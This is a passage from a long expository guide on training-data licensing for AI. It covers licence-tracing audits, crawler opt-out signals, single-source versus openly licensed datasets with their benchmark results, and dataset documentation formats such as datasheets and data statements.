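| Content by volume with such a licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content by volume with a restriction at a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content by volume with a restricted source but a permissive or missing dataset licence | 79% | 55% | 65% |

The restrictions on text came largely from models whose terms forbid competing uses. The researchers grouped these terms with non-commercial ones. The restrictions on speech and video came mostly from websites and social media. YouTube supplied 69% of the speech and 71% of the video, and its terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site even when the uploader has chosen a permissive licence.

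The figure of 99.8% overstates how much of the text anyone had actually restricted. Encyclopaedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied more than one trillion of the 2.1 trillion tokens of text. Wikipedia's licence allows commercial use, so most of that text cannot have come from a restricted source. The researchers recorded source terms for whole datasets, so one restricted source appears to have been enough for everything in a dataset to count as restricted. Counting this way follows the intersection rule and gives a good measure of how many datasets a cautious developer would have to give up or take apart.

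Repackaging datasets into collections makes it harder for developers to separate out the data they can use, because most collections do not list the licences of their parts. When researchers counted text datasets individually, 60% more were commercially licensed than when they counted by collection, so a collection can contain a lot of usable data.

### Following licences down the chain

Both audits relied on people to read the documents. A later study from LG AI Research, *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), used an AI agent instead. Starting from 3,612 popular datasets, the agent looked up each one's licence and what it was made from, then what those components were made from, and so on. It found 17,429 datasets, models, websites and tools, and the longest chain of components had 16 steps.

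The researchers scored each component from 1 (riskiest) to 5 (safest) on 14 criteria, such as whether its licence allows changes and whether it contains personal data. To get the overall score for a dataset, they took the worst score on each criterion among the dataset and all its ancestors, then added these up with weights:

overall score = w₁ × min(R₁) + w₂ × min(R₂) + …

R₁ stands for the scores on the first criterion and w₁ for its weight. This is a graded version of the intersection rule. Suppose one ancestor scores 5 for its licence and 2 for privacy, and another scores 1 and 5. The dataset can score at most 1 for its licence and 2 for privacy, which makes it riskier than either ancestor.

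Of 2,852 datasets whose own terms allowed commercial use, only 605 (21%) still looked safe for it once the researchers took their ancestors into account. UltraFeedback, for example, has an MIT licence and seems low-risk by itself, but it was moved to the riskiest class because its ancestors include GPT-4 and Common Crawl. The researchers also checked 25,266 direct links between a dataset and an ingredient, and judged that 9,905 of them involved redistribution that broke the ingredient's terms.

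These results depend heavily on the scoring. LG put Common Crawl in the riskiest class and did not discount risk from distant sources, so a remote ancestor can disqualify a dataset. A developer who believes that training on public web pages is fair use would accept many more than 605 datasets. The agent also found licence terms for fewer than half of the components, mainly because there were none online.

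The case for automating the search is stronger. On 216 test datasets, the agent's lists of ingredients overlapped 81% with the correct lists, compared with 64% for trained lawyers working alone. The agent took 53 seconds and cost 29 cents per dataset, while a lawyer took 40 minutes and cost $207. LG was testing its own product, but savings that large would leave money to pay a person to check the agent's work.

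In their audits, researchers at Queen's University in Canada have traced licences from datasets to models trained on them, and then to programs on GitHub that use those models. In the 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that 35.5% of the steps from model to program replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

Even a correct permissive label may not be enough to give permission. The MIT and Apache licences let people reuse a work on condition that they pass on the licence text and any copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of the datasets with such labels did not include the licence text. Among models trained on datasets that had both the text and a notice, only about 28% kept the notice. The paper warns that people who reuse such datasets could fall outside the licence and have no permission. That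 is possible, but the risk is smaller than with a label like the one on Books3, because a curator who chose the MIT label at least meant to allow reuse, while the owners of the works in Books3 had allowed nothing.

The newest of these audits, from July 2026, covers 232,270 chains of datasets, models and programs. Jewitt and colleagues found that 62.3% of the chains included at least one part with no declared licence. In chains where every part had one, permissive licences lasted from the dataset to the program 95.1% of the time, while every type of licence with stronger conditions lasted less than 7% of the time. For instance, the Wukong100m dataset forbids commercial use, but none of the 89 models trained on it kept that restriction.

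One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an Apache-licensed small language model that 1,656 programs on GitHub use. Its makers list 21 training datasets. Nine of these have no declared licence, and three have share-alike terms that the Apache label does not reflect. The makers still disclosed more than most, since only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data in a form that software can read. The audit could not cover models without such a declaration, and their licensing may be better or worse.

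The audit compared labels, and a changed label does not prove that anyone broke a licence. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) explain that many AI model licences let developers put their own code under a different licence if they include the model's original terms. A developer who does this properly could still appear in the figures as having dropped the restriction. The share of real violations is therefore probably lower than the share of changed labels, though compliant developers seem unlikely to account for most of the drop from 100% to below 7%.

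The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence was trained on a dataset without one. ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled pictures, was used in 243 models and, through them, in 1,709 programs. Settling the status of a few such datasets would clarify the permissions for many models and programs. Their curators would need to get permission from the photographers and writers as well as choose a licence.

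### Licences written for machine learning

Most common licences were not designed for training data, so some researchers have tried to write ones that are. The Montreal Data License is an early attempt. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) describes its generator, a questionnaire that turns a curator's answers into licence terms for a dataset, so the curator can make choices about machine learning without drafting legal text. If BirdNotes' curator wanted to allow research models but not commercial chatbots, a purpose-built licence could state this directly and avoid the argument over whether a chatbot is a "derivative work".

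*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* recommends adding rules on acceptable behaviour to such licences, but names two obstacles. Many important datasets already come with the terms of the platform they were made on, and a developer may give a model a more permissive licence than its training data had.

The 2026 audit suggests that the second obstacle is serious. Licences written for AI models often forbid uses such as surveillance, yet only 4.2% of them carried over from a model to the programs built on it. Of 321 programs that used the code-writing model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 dropped its AI-specific licence. Better wording can't help if the next person replaces the whole licence. The Montreal licence also doesn't solve the original problem, because a curator who fills in the questionnaire still can't give away Ana's rights.

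### Refusals outside the licence

Ana is unlikely to write a licence, but she might put her name across the picture, add a copyright line to the caption or fill in the copyright field on her camera. The forum's operator might forbid scraping in its terms or block certain crawlers. Under the intersection rule, a refusal in any of these places counts as another layer, so a developer has to check them all.

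*How Do Data Owners Say No?* checked CommonPool for copyright notices in captions, visible text and metadata. In a sample of 4.8 million English-language items, fewer than 1% of those with a notice had it in more than one of these places, so checking only one is not enough.

Watermarks were more common than notices but harder to detect. The researchers checked 955 images by hand and found watermarks on 106, or 11%, whereas the three searches for notices had flagged only 2.6% of items. The curators of LAION-5B had published a watermark score for each image to help users avoid watermarked images. At the usual cut-off, only about a third of the images flagged by the score had a watermark, and it missed almost half of the watermarked images.

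A copyright notice or watermark shows that someone claims ownership of a picture, but not what they allow others to do with it, so it isn't exactly a refusal. Ana might add one and still be happy for researchers to use her picture. But a notice or watermark makes it harder for a developer to argue in court that they didn't know the picture was protected.

Websites' terms are more explicit. The researchers read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images in their sample. About 60% of the images from these domains came from sites that prohibit scraping, and a third came from sites that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use.

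Even these figures leave out the terms of many sites, because CommonPool gives the address of each image file but not of the page where it appeared, and many sites store their images with another company. If Ana's forum keeps its images on Amazon's servers, a reader who follows the address finds Amazon's terms instead of the forum's. More than a quarter of the images from the top 50 domains were on content-delivery networks, which store and deliver files for other websites. The curators extracted the image links from archived web pages, so they could have kept the page addresses too, and the researchers recommend that future curators do so.

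Site operators also use robots.txt, and many block AI crawlers by name. Among images from sites whose robots.txt file mentioned OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, 93% came from sites that blocked it entirely. Among images from sites with a rule for all crawlers, only 3.9% came from sites where that rule blocked them entirely. The standard tool for downloading CommonPool's images does not identify itself as GPTBot or any other AI crawler, so blocks aimed at those names do not stop it.

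A dataset can also miss restrictions that a site adds after it has been crawled. Common Crawl follows robots.txt, but sites that supplied many of the sampled images now block its crawler. The researchers suspect that the operators added the block after Common Crawl had archived their pages. New users of CommonPool still download the images from those sites.

### One opt-out for several companies

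A site operator who wants to refuse AI training currently has to find the name of each new crawler and add it to robots.txt. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, set up a working group on AI preferences nearly two years ago to find a better method. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that by early November the group had adopted two drafts, one defining the uses a site can allow or refuse and the other specifying how to state those choices in robots.txt. The participants had nearly agreed on what counts as AI training and, after more heated debate, on what counts as search. They were still arguing about other uses, such as when a finished model looks up a page to answer a question.

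Meanwhile, on 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a simpler proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, drafted by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. In an ordinary robots.txt file, each group of rules begins with the name of a crawler. Kelley proposes replacing that name with a word for a purpose, such as AI training. A site operator can then refuse training for the whole site or for certain folders with a few lines that apply to every participating company. Because the file format stays the same, many existing crawlers could start reading the new rule sooner than under the working group's own draft.

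The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft. Cooper thinks it may become the standard in practice anyway, since the largest AI and search companies have promised to support it by 2027. She criticises it for covering only training. Google and Microsoft, which together have almost the entire web search market, could have given sites an equally simple way to accept search while refusing training.

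The companies may also apply the same rule differently. At Google it will cover "grounding", in which the Gemini model consults web pages while answering, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* mentions only the training of foundational generative models. Some site operators now opt out of Microsoft's AI training with two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, which Rijo reports will stop working for that purpose on 1 March 2027.

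All four companies are joining voluntarily. There is some outside pressure, since most of the largest American and European model developers have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to follow machine-readable preferences.

For Ana, the new rule has two weaknesses. The forum's operator controls robots.txt, so she can't use it to allow or refuse training against the operator's wishes. The rule also works only when a crawler visits the site. A developer who downloads FineWeb gets Ana's paragraphs from Hugging Face without reading her forum's robots.txt, and FineWeb does not record whether the site had refused.

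## Collecting from a single source to keep permissions clear

To check the permissions for BirdNotes, a developer has to read a museum's licence, a forum's terms and a model's terms, and still won't know what each forum member wanted. If the curator had used only the museum's field guide, the developer would have one licence to read. In *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), Junyu Chen, Norihiro Yoshida and Hiroaki Takada advise curators to keep the data source "as homogeneous as possible".

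They argue that a curator with a single source controls where the data comes from, knows what permissions came with it, and can correct the dataset at once if something goes wrong. Suppose the museum discovers that it never owned the drawings in its field guide. A curator who used only the field guide knows immediately which dataset to fix and whom to ask, while the curator of BirdNotes first has to work out which entries came from the museum.

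Chen and colleagues make four other recommendations. Developers should choose datasets whose licences suit their purpose and check the datasets behind any open-source project they use commercially. Curators should publish under a formal licence, because a note that only asks for a citation leaves other uses unclear. Finally, the whole field should improve the ways it holds people to account for datasets.

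### The 2022 survey

The recommendations come from a survey that Chen and colleagues carried out between April and December 2022. They used the goal-question-metric method, in which researchers set a goal, break it into questions, and choose metrics to answer each question. Their two goals were to find out whether machine-learning datasets have licensing problems and whether developers can easily follow the licences. From these goals, they derived seven questions and 12 metrics.

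The researchers took the 70 most popular GitHub repositories (project pages) for each of five topics in image recognition. Dropping those that were only lists or summaries left 311, and removing duplicates left 263. Only 116 of these named the datasets they used, which came to 42 image datasets in total.

The researchers could not establish where the images in 22 of the datasets came from. They counted "the internet" as an unknown source. They wrote to 14 curators and received 12 replies, but this reduced the number of datasets with unknown sources only to 21. The replies were more useful on licensing, showing that four datasets whose commercial status had been unclear did not allow commercial use.

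Of the 21 datasets with a known source, ten consisted of the curators' own images, four came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, four from other datasets and three from non-profit projects. In 12 of the 21, the dataset's licence was compatible with the permissions for the images.

Chen and colleagues then looked at the 70 systems that stated both their own licence and their datasets. All 70 had licences that allowed commercial use. Ten were compatible with the licences of their datasets, 31 were incompatible, and 29 could not be classified because the datasets' terms were unclear.

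"Incompatible" is a strong word for some of these cases. A repository's licence normally covers its code, and someone who shares a program for training on ImageNet may not have copied or sold any of its pictures. The 31 cases are better understood as systems whose licence could mislead a company into thinking it may use everything commercially.

The survey is also small, covers only images and has some errors. In a preliminary study of 40 datasets, the numbers of commercial, non-commercial and unclear datasets add up to 44. In their discussion of the 70 systems, the researchers say 29 are incompatible, but that was the figure before the curators replied. These errors matter little to the general finding that licences are often missing or in conflict, because the much larger audits by Mahari, Longpre and their colleagues found the same. The advice about single sources doesn't depend on the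 survey's numbers.

### Does the survey support the advice?

None of the 12 metrics compares single-source datasets with mixed ones, so Chen and colleagues did not test whether single-source datasets had clearer licences, fewer conflicts or faster corrections. Their advice is still a reasonable judgement, because they had spent months trying to find out where datasets came from.

Some of the researchers' own cases suggest that collecting from a single source doesn't always keep permissions clear. The four Flickr datasets each came from one platform, yet it remained unknown whether they could be used commercially. Flickr's members choose their own licences, so a dataset from the site can include both images that anyone may sell and images that nobody may copy. The researchers asked the curators whether they had selected images with a particular licence, and the only one who replied said they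 had not.

The ten datasets of curators' own images fit the advice better, since the curator and the rights holder are usually the same. Most of them did not allow commercial use, though, so a single source can make it easy to find out whether a use is permitted but does not guarantee that it is.

Labels can add a second set of terms even when the same ones cover all the images. ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes, restricts its images to non-commercial use but offers its annotations under a permissive licence. FFHQ, a dataset of faces from Flickr, instead restricts its annotations to non-commercial use, while its images come under Flickr's terms. A developer who reads only one licence in either dataset could easily misjudge what is permitted.

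Chen and colleagues cite two earlier works in support of using a homogeneous source, but neither recommends it. Barclay and colleagues designed their bill of materials for scientists who combine data from partners, open-data providers and commercial suppliers. They assume a "diverse combination" of sources and try to make it traceable. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) proposes documents and named owners for each stage of a dataset's life. Its template includes a question about where the data should come from, but doesn't favour one source over several. The paper even advises against building a new dataset when an existing one, or a combination of existing ones, would do. Both works support the more modest claim that curators should know and record their sources.

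### Twenty sources or one

There is still a simple argument from probability for using fewer sources. Suppose each source has a 5% chance of carrying a restriction that nobody has noticed, and that these chances are independent. With n sources, the chance of at least one hidden restriction is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If each source independently has a 5% chance of being restricted, the chance that a dataset includes at least one restricted source rises to 23% with five sources and 64% with twenty. Under the intersection rule, one restricted source can rule out a use for the whole dataset.

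But the same calculation applies to the rights holders within a source. Suppose Ana's forum has 1,000 members, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having posted someone else's work, as Ana did if her brother took the kingfisher photograph. The chance that the forum contains at least one such post is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A curator who replaced twenty sources with this forum would have gained almost nothing, because the number of websites is a poor guide to risk when each has thousands of contributors.

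The amount of data a curator could lose also matters. Suppose each source independently has a 5% chance of being bad, and the curator can remove the bad ones. The expected loss is 5% of the data whether it comes from one source or from twenty of equal size, but a single source carries a 5% chance of losing everything, while twenty carry only a 1.6% chance of losing a fifth or more. A curator who has recorded the source of every item may reasonably prefer twenty sources. Someone who can't separate the items afterwards is safer with one, and developers who have already trained a model on the data are usually in this position.

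A more practical advantage of a single source is that the curator has time to check it properly. If careful checking cuts the chance of a hidden restriction from 5% to 0.5% per source, the chance of at least one among twenty sources is only 9.5%. A few hours spent on each source's terms could therefore achieve much of what the single-source rule is meant to, provided the terms are clear enough to check.

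These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the 5%. Real sources are also not independent. If several copied from the same pirate library, they would all turn out to be restricted.

### One owner, one platform or one kind of licence

The advice is hard to assess partly because "homogeneous" can describe at least three different arrangements.

| What the items share | What the curator knows | What may still vary |
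|---|---|---|
| One owner | Who can give permission, and whom to ask if it changes | The rights of people in the pictures, and the terms of any labels added later |
| One platform | The platform's terms | Each member's licence, and whether the member held the rights |
| One kind of licence | Which uses the stated licences allow | Whether the right person chose each licence |

Only collecting from a single owner clearly offers all the benefits that Chen and colleagues describe. Few owners have enough material to train a large model, so most curators who want uniform permissions have to get them from many owners.

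One way to keep permissions clear is to write the terms first and collect only from people who accept them. Sony AI did this for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Developers can use it to test whether vision models work worse for some groups than for others, but it is not meant as a general training set.

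Participants submitted pictures of themselves through companies that Sony AI hired to recruit them. The consent forms explained how Sony AI would use and disclose the data, including biometric and other sensitive information. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony AI has committed to replacing withdrawn images as far as it can. The median payment to the people in the pictures was 12 times the applicable minimum wage. Software painted over bystanders and details such as number plates, and people then checked every image.

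Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 datasets of people that researchers had used to study fairness. Only four mentioned consent, and the creators of seven well-known ones had withdrawn them. FHIBE's permissions are much clearer, though they still depend partly on trust. Participants had to affirm that they held the rights to their pictures, the same kind of promise Reddit asks of its users. Sony AI reduced the remaining risk by excluding images with prominent logos and other third-party material.

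Asking people individually also let Sony AI decide whom to include. About 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% of COCO, a standard image dataset collected from the web. Only 4.4% of FHIBE's images come from Europe, and some combinations of age, ancestry, skin tone and pronouns also have few images. FHIBE has 1,234 such groups, with a median of nine images each.

The main limitation is scale. Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) describes the dataset as "three years in the making", and CommonPool has more than a million times as many samples. This approach is realistic for a test set or specialised fine-tuning set, but it is hard to see how anyone could collect billions of images this way.

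Licensed image libraries offer more scale but less individual control. Photographers who join a stock library accept a standard agreement, so a developer can deal with one company. Adobe, for instance, trained its image generator Firefly on its own stock library, and Bria licenses pictures from image agencies for its models. The agreement matters more than having all the pictures in one place. It may cover the photographer's copyright without settling what the people in the pictures agreed to. Xiang and colleagues warn that datasets of third-party licensed images often lack informed consent and compensation.

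### Many sources with open licences

Curators of text have mostly tried the third arrangement, in which the sources differ but the licences are alike. The best-documented example is the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte dataset described in *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025). Its 30 sources include research papers, computer code, patents, old books, parliamentary debates and Wikipedia. Using this many sources is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues advise.

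All the sources contain text that is either in the public domain, meaning that no copyright applies, or under an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues define an open licence as one that lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. They accept conditions such as crediting the author, but exclude licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations. They also leave out text written by language models, because it is unsettled whether someone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

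Common Corpus (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar policy in more languages and contains about two trillion tokens. A third dataset, KL3M, has a stricter policy that also rules out share-alike licences. This excludes Wikipedia and much other material, leaving almost only government documents.

An open licence gives permission in advance, but the person who chose it may not have had AI in mind. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that most open licences expressly cover media and formats not yet invented. Open licences also deal mainly with copyright. If Ana published a photograph of her brother under a Creative Commons licence, developers would have her permission to copy it, but her brother might still object to their using his face.

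### When the open licence is wrong

If a dataset is limited to one kind of licence, its permissions are only as reliable as the licence labels on the works. "Licence laundering" means republishing a work under a false licence, as happened with Books3. A curator who searches for open licences will collect laundered works along with genuinely open ones, because both carry the same labels.

Kandpal and colleagues included a source only when they were confident that the copyright holder had provided the licence information. To find openly licensed web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. Many matches were misleading. For example, a page might display a properly credited, openly licensed photograph beside an unlicensed article. The curators checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and kept only those where all the content had a Creative Commons licence.

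The curators took similar care with YouTube, where a Creative Commons licence is no evidence that the uploader made the video. They picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material and transcribed 1.1 million videos from them.

Teams building openly licensed datasets have disagreed about which licence labels to trust. Langlais and colleagues included transcripts of about two million videos from a dataset called YouTube Commons, and used the catalogue OpenAlex to find openly licensed research papers. Kandpal and colleagues rejected both sources because they did not trust the licence information enough. The two teams accepted nearly the same licences but disagreed about what evidence was enough to show that a licence was real. A developer who knows only that a dataset is "openly licensed" cannot tell which standard its curators applied.

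Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Dynaword*, propose recording the evidence for a text's licence. Their dataset, Danish Dynaword, requires what they call a traceable licence. For example, a record stating that *Alice in Wonderland* is in the public domain should also say that its author died in 1898, so that anyone can check the reasoning. When maintainers can't settle a licence themselves, they may ask university lawyers.

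This approach has already helped Enevoldsen and colleagues deal with a mistake. An earlier dataset, Danish Gigaword, included film subtitles that had seemed openly licensed but contained copyrighted text. They left those samples out of Danish Dynaword and keep a public log of changes, so users can see which sources they have excluded. Chen and colleagues hoped that a single source would allow quick corrections, but Danish Dynaword's versions and source records allow them in a dataset with many sources.

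Even careful checks leave some errors. For example, a government report in the public domain may quote a book that is still in copyright. Kandpal and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, and they also warn that owners may have changed the licences on their work since then.

### What open licensing costs in performance

To compare datasets fairly, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models (1.7 billion weights) on 28 billion tokens from each. The table shows some of the results, in per cent. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. MMLU consists of exam questions on academic and professional subjects. Both offer four choices, so guessing would score about 25.

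| Training data | Licensing | HellaSwag | MMLU | Published average, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Open, without share-alike | 29.9 | 26.3 | 36.2 |
| Common Corpus | Open | 33.6 | 27.0 | 37.6 |
| Common Pile, filtered | Open | 39.9 | 29.5 | 40.8 |
| The Pile | Mixed or unclear | 35.8 | 27.8 | 39.6 |
| FineWeb | Mostly unlicensed web pages | 48.2 | 29.1 | 43.7 |

Models trained on the filtered Common Pile scored higher than those trained on the other open datasets or the older Pile, but about three points lower on average than those trained on FineWeb. KL3M, which has the narrowest range of sources, came last. This is some evidence that models learn less from uniform datasets, though the datasets also differ in language and cleaning. Common Corpus in particular was at a disadvantage on English tests because much of it is in other languages.

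The Common Pile trails FineWeb most on everyday knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text from personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile largely lacks. Ana's three paragraphs about kingfishers are this kind of text. People who write about their hobbies seldom attach a licence, so a curator who requires one will miss most of what they write. The Common Pile's small advantage on MMLU means little because all these models scored close to chance.

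The researchers also trained Comma, a larger model with seven billion weights, on one trillion tokens from the Common Pile. It averaged 54.7 on 11 tests, slightly ahead of five models of the same size trained on as much unlicensed text, including Meta's first LLaMA model, which scored 53.4.

That average combines strong and weak results. Comma did very well on the two programming tests, thanks to the large amount of openly licensed code. Without those tests, its average is 58.9, about a point below the best four of the other five models. On HellaSwag it scored 62.6, while the others scored between 70 and 78. That weakness might matter more for a general chatbot than the average suggests, but the open dataset could be the better choice for a programming assistant.

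These results show that open licensing need not make a model much worse when the amount of training is the same. The harder problem is finding enough text. About three-quarters of the raw Common Pile by size is computer code and patents. After filtering, 1.8 of the 7.6 terabytes remained, or roughly 460 billion tokens. To reach one trillion, the curators repeated many of the better sources six times. For a second model trained on two trillion tokens, they repeated some sources up to 16 times. This second model did well against models from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers think the repetition limited its performance.

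For comparison, Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 71.3 on the same 11 tests. It was also trained with newer methods, so licensing does not explain the whole gap. But training a model on that much openly licensed text would require either finding far more of it or repeating it many times.

Langlais and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Common Corpus, which they consider large enough only for small models. They trained two, with 350 million and 1.2 billion weights. The larger one almost matched Google's similarly sized Gemma 3 on a grammar test in many languages, scoring 79.7% against 79.9%. On a test that asks which of two endings is right for a short story, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 52.6% against Gemma's 59.4%. One would expect roughly this combination of sound grammar and little grasp of ordinary events from a model trained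 on old books, official documents and scientific papers.

### What it leaves out

Open licences also affect whose writing a model learns from. The public-domain books and newspapers in Common Corpus are mostly at least 80 years old and often contain views that readers would now find offensive. Langlais and colleagues built a classifier to filter out the worst of it. Scanning errors are another difficulty. Enevoldsen and colleagues examined the Danish part of Common Corpus for their own dataset, but found most of the text unreadable and left it out.

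Danish Dynaword contains 4.8 billion tokens, compared with about 26 billion in the Danish part of FineWeb. Dynaword has very little social media and a disproportionate amount of legal text. Enevoldsen and colleagues trained models on it from scratch and found them on average 26% better at predicting Danish text than models trained on Danish Gigaword. With equal amounts of data, the improvement was still 18%. Because Dynaword and Gigaword are both openly licensed, these results show that careful curation can improve an open dataset, but they don't measure how much worse a model performs without text from the open web.

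Openly licensed datasets also contain material that web crawls miss. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest web domains in FineWeb and found that fewer than 2% of the pages overlapped. Many Common Corpus documents were PDFs, while general web crawls mostly collect ordinary web pages. Adding an open dataset to a crawl could therefore benefit a developer, but the combined data would lack the uniform permissions that made the open dataset attractive.

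### Accepting whatever nobody has refused

Curators can get much more text if they require only that nobody has refused permission, rather than requiring an open licence. The Swiss language model Apertus was trained on data collected this way. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the pretraining data as "openly available", which is a weaker condition than openly licensed, though the model is sometimes grouped with openly licensed projects. Most of the people who wrote the web pages in the data never gave a licence.

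The developers removed pages from sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages that crawlers had saved in earlier years. This partly solves CommonPool's problem with blocks added after a crawl. The developers also filtered out some personal information and toxic text, and excluded fine-tuning datasets with unsuitable licences.

The result was enough text to train on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, over seven times the size of Common Corpus. The developers trained models with eight billion and 70 billion weights. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that these were the strongest on multilingual tests among fully open models, which are published with everything needed to inspect and reproduce their training. They also used a training method that makes a model less likely to repeat its sources word for word, and found that it worked even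 for passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

Apertus therefore avoids most of the shortage that limited Comma, but its permissions are much weaker. If Ana's forum had no block in January 2025, the developers could have included her posts without asking her or the forum. A block added that February would have been too late for this dataset.

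## Standard documents for describing a dataset

Apertus's developers left sites that blocked AI crawlers out of its training data. Nobody could tell this from the text itself, so the developers had to write it down. Since 2018, several groups have proposed standard documents for this kind of information, so that curators know what to record and readers know where to find it.

The formats are easiest to compare on a single dataset. Suppose a university publishes HarbourTalk, 300 hours of speech from a port town, for training speech-recognition software. Volunteers recorded 210 hours in the town library. The other 90 hours are calls to a local radio phone-in, including one from a caller named Ana about kingfishers.

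### Datasheets

Makers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, propose doing the same for data. They first circulated the idea in March 2018 and refined their questions over about a year, partly by trying them out with product teams at two American technology companies. The 2020 version has just over 50 questions in seven groups:

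- Motivation: why the curator made the dataset, and who paid for it.
- Composition: what each item is, how many there are, what errors or sensitive information they contain, and whether the dataset relies on outside material that may disappear.
- Collection: how and when the curator got the data, what the workers earned, and whether the people in the data knew and agreed.
- Processing: what the curator cleaned or labelled, and whether the raw data still exists.
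- Uses: what others have done with the dataset, and what they should not do with it.
- Distribution: who can get the dataset, under what licence, and with what restrictions from third parties.
- Maintenance: who looks after the dataset, how to reach them, and how they handle updates.

The curator reads all the questions before collecting any data, then answers each group at the matching stage of the work. The answers are mainly for developers choosing a dataset, though Gebru and colleagues also hope to help policy makers and the people whose data it contains. Gebru and colleagues want curators to write the answers by hand, because thinking about a question early may lead them to change their plans. If HarbourTalk's curators read the question about withdrawing consent before they mix hundreds of anonymous recordings together, they can still give each volunteer a receipt with clip numbers.

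Product teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them among the other sections. After hearing from lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead, such as the exact language people agreed to when they gave consent.

### A vague answer and a useful one

A curator can answer every question and still tell the reader very little. The following two sets of answers for HarbourTalk are invented, but both could be true.

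| Question | Vague answer | Answer a reader could act on |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the recordings come from? | Volunteers and publicly available broadcasts. | 412 volunteers recorded 210 hours in Harbour Library from March to June 2025. The other 90 hours are calls that Radio Harbour broadcast from 2014 to 2019 and supplied from its archive. The "source" column marks each clip as V (volunteer) or R (radio). |
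| Did the speakers consent? | We followed all applicable laws. | Volunteers signed the attached form, which allows speech recognition, including commercial products, but forbids voice cloning. Callers knew they were on the radio. Nobody asked them about this dataset. |
| Can they withdraw? | We take privacy seriously and consider all requests. | Yes. Volunteers should send the clip number on their receipt, and callers the date of their call. We delete the clip within 30 days and publish its number so that other users can delete their copies. |
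| Who maintains the dataset? | The authors. | The university library's data desk, until at least December 2030. Its email address is at the top of this page. New versions come out each January and July, with a list of changes. |

With the answers on the right, a company building transcription software can keep the volunteers' clips and drop the calls. A company that wants to clone voices can see that it needs a different dataset. Ana learns that nobody asked her, and how to get her call removed. With only the answers on the left, all of them would have to look for the authors' contact details.

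The useful answers also state that the callers never agreed to be in the dataset. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, tell curators to say explicitly when they lack information. They also suggest having someone from outside the project interview a team member, using the headings as questions, which should expose answers like those on the left.

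Gebru and colleagues did not design datasheets to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. Ana can learn from HarbourTalk's datasheet that the dataset includes calls from the years when she rang the station, but she needs a manifest to find her own calls.

### Describing the speakers

Speech-recognition software works better for people who resemble the speakers in its training data. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes a format specifically for documenting language data, partly to address this problem. A data statement describes the speakers and the people who labelled their words, including age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. It also explains why the curator chose the material, identifies the language with a standard code and a description, and records the setting, subject matter and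 sound quality.

HarbourTalk's data statement might show that most volunteers were over 60, because the library's recording booth was open only on weekday mornings. A developer making an app for teenagers would then know to test it on younger voices first.

One of Bender and Friedman's examples covers about 19,000 tweets that researchers labelled for a study of hate speech. The researchers found the tweets by searching for contentious terms, starting with suggestions from feminist Facebook groups and adding others by intuition. They also collected tweets from some people who used the terms often. A developer who reads this will know not to treat the collection as a typical sample of Twitter.

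Bender and Friedman want the full statement to appear in the paper that introduces a dataset and in the documentation of systems built with it. They ask researchers who use the dataset later to include a summary of 60 to 100 words in their own papers, so that the information reaches readers who would not look up the full statement.

For a dataset built from earlier ones, the 2018 format requires the earlier data statements as an appendix, which could become very long after several rounds of reuse. Under McMillan-Major and Bender's 2024 guide, the third version of the format, curators need only link to the immediate sources. If dataset C comes from B, and B from A, C's curator links to B alone. This keeps the document short, but a dead link to B would also cut readers off from A, so curators should include enough detail for each statement to make sense by itself.

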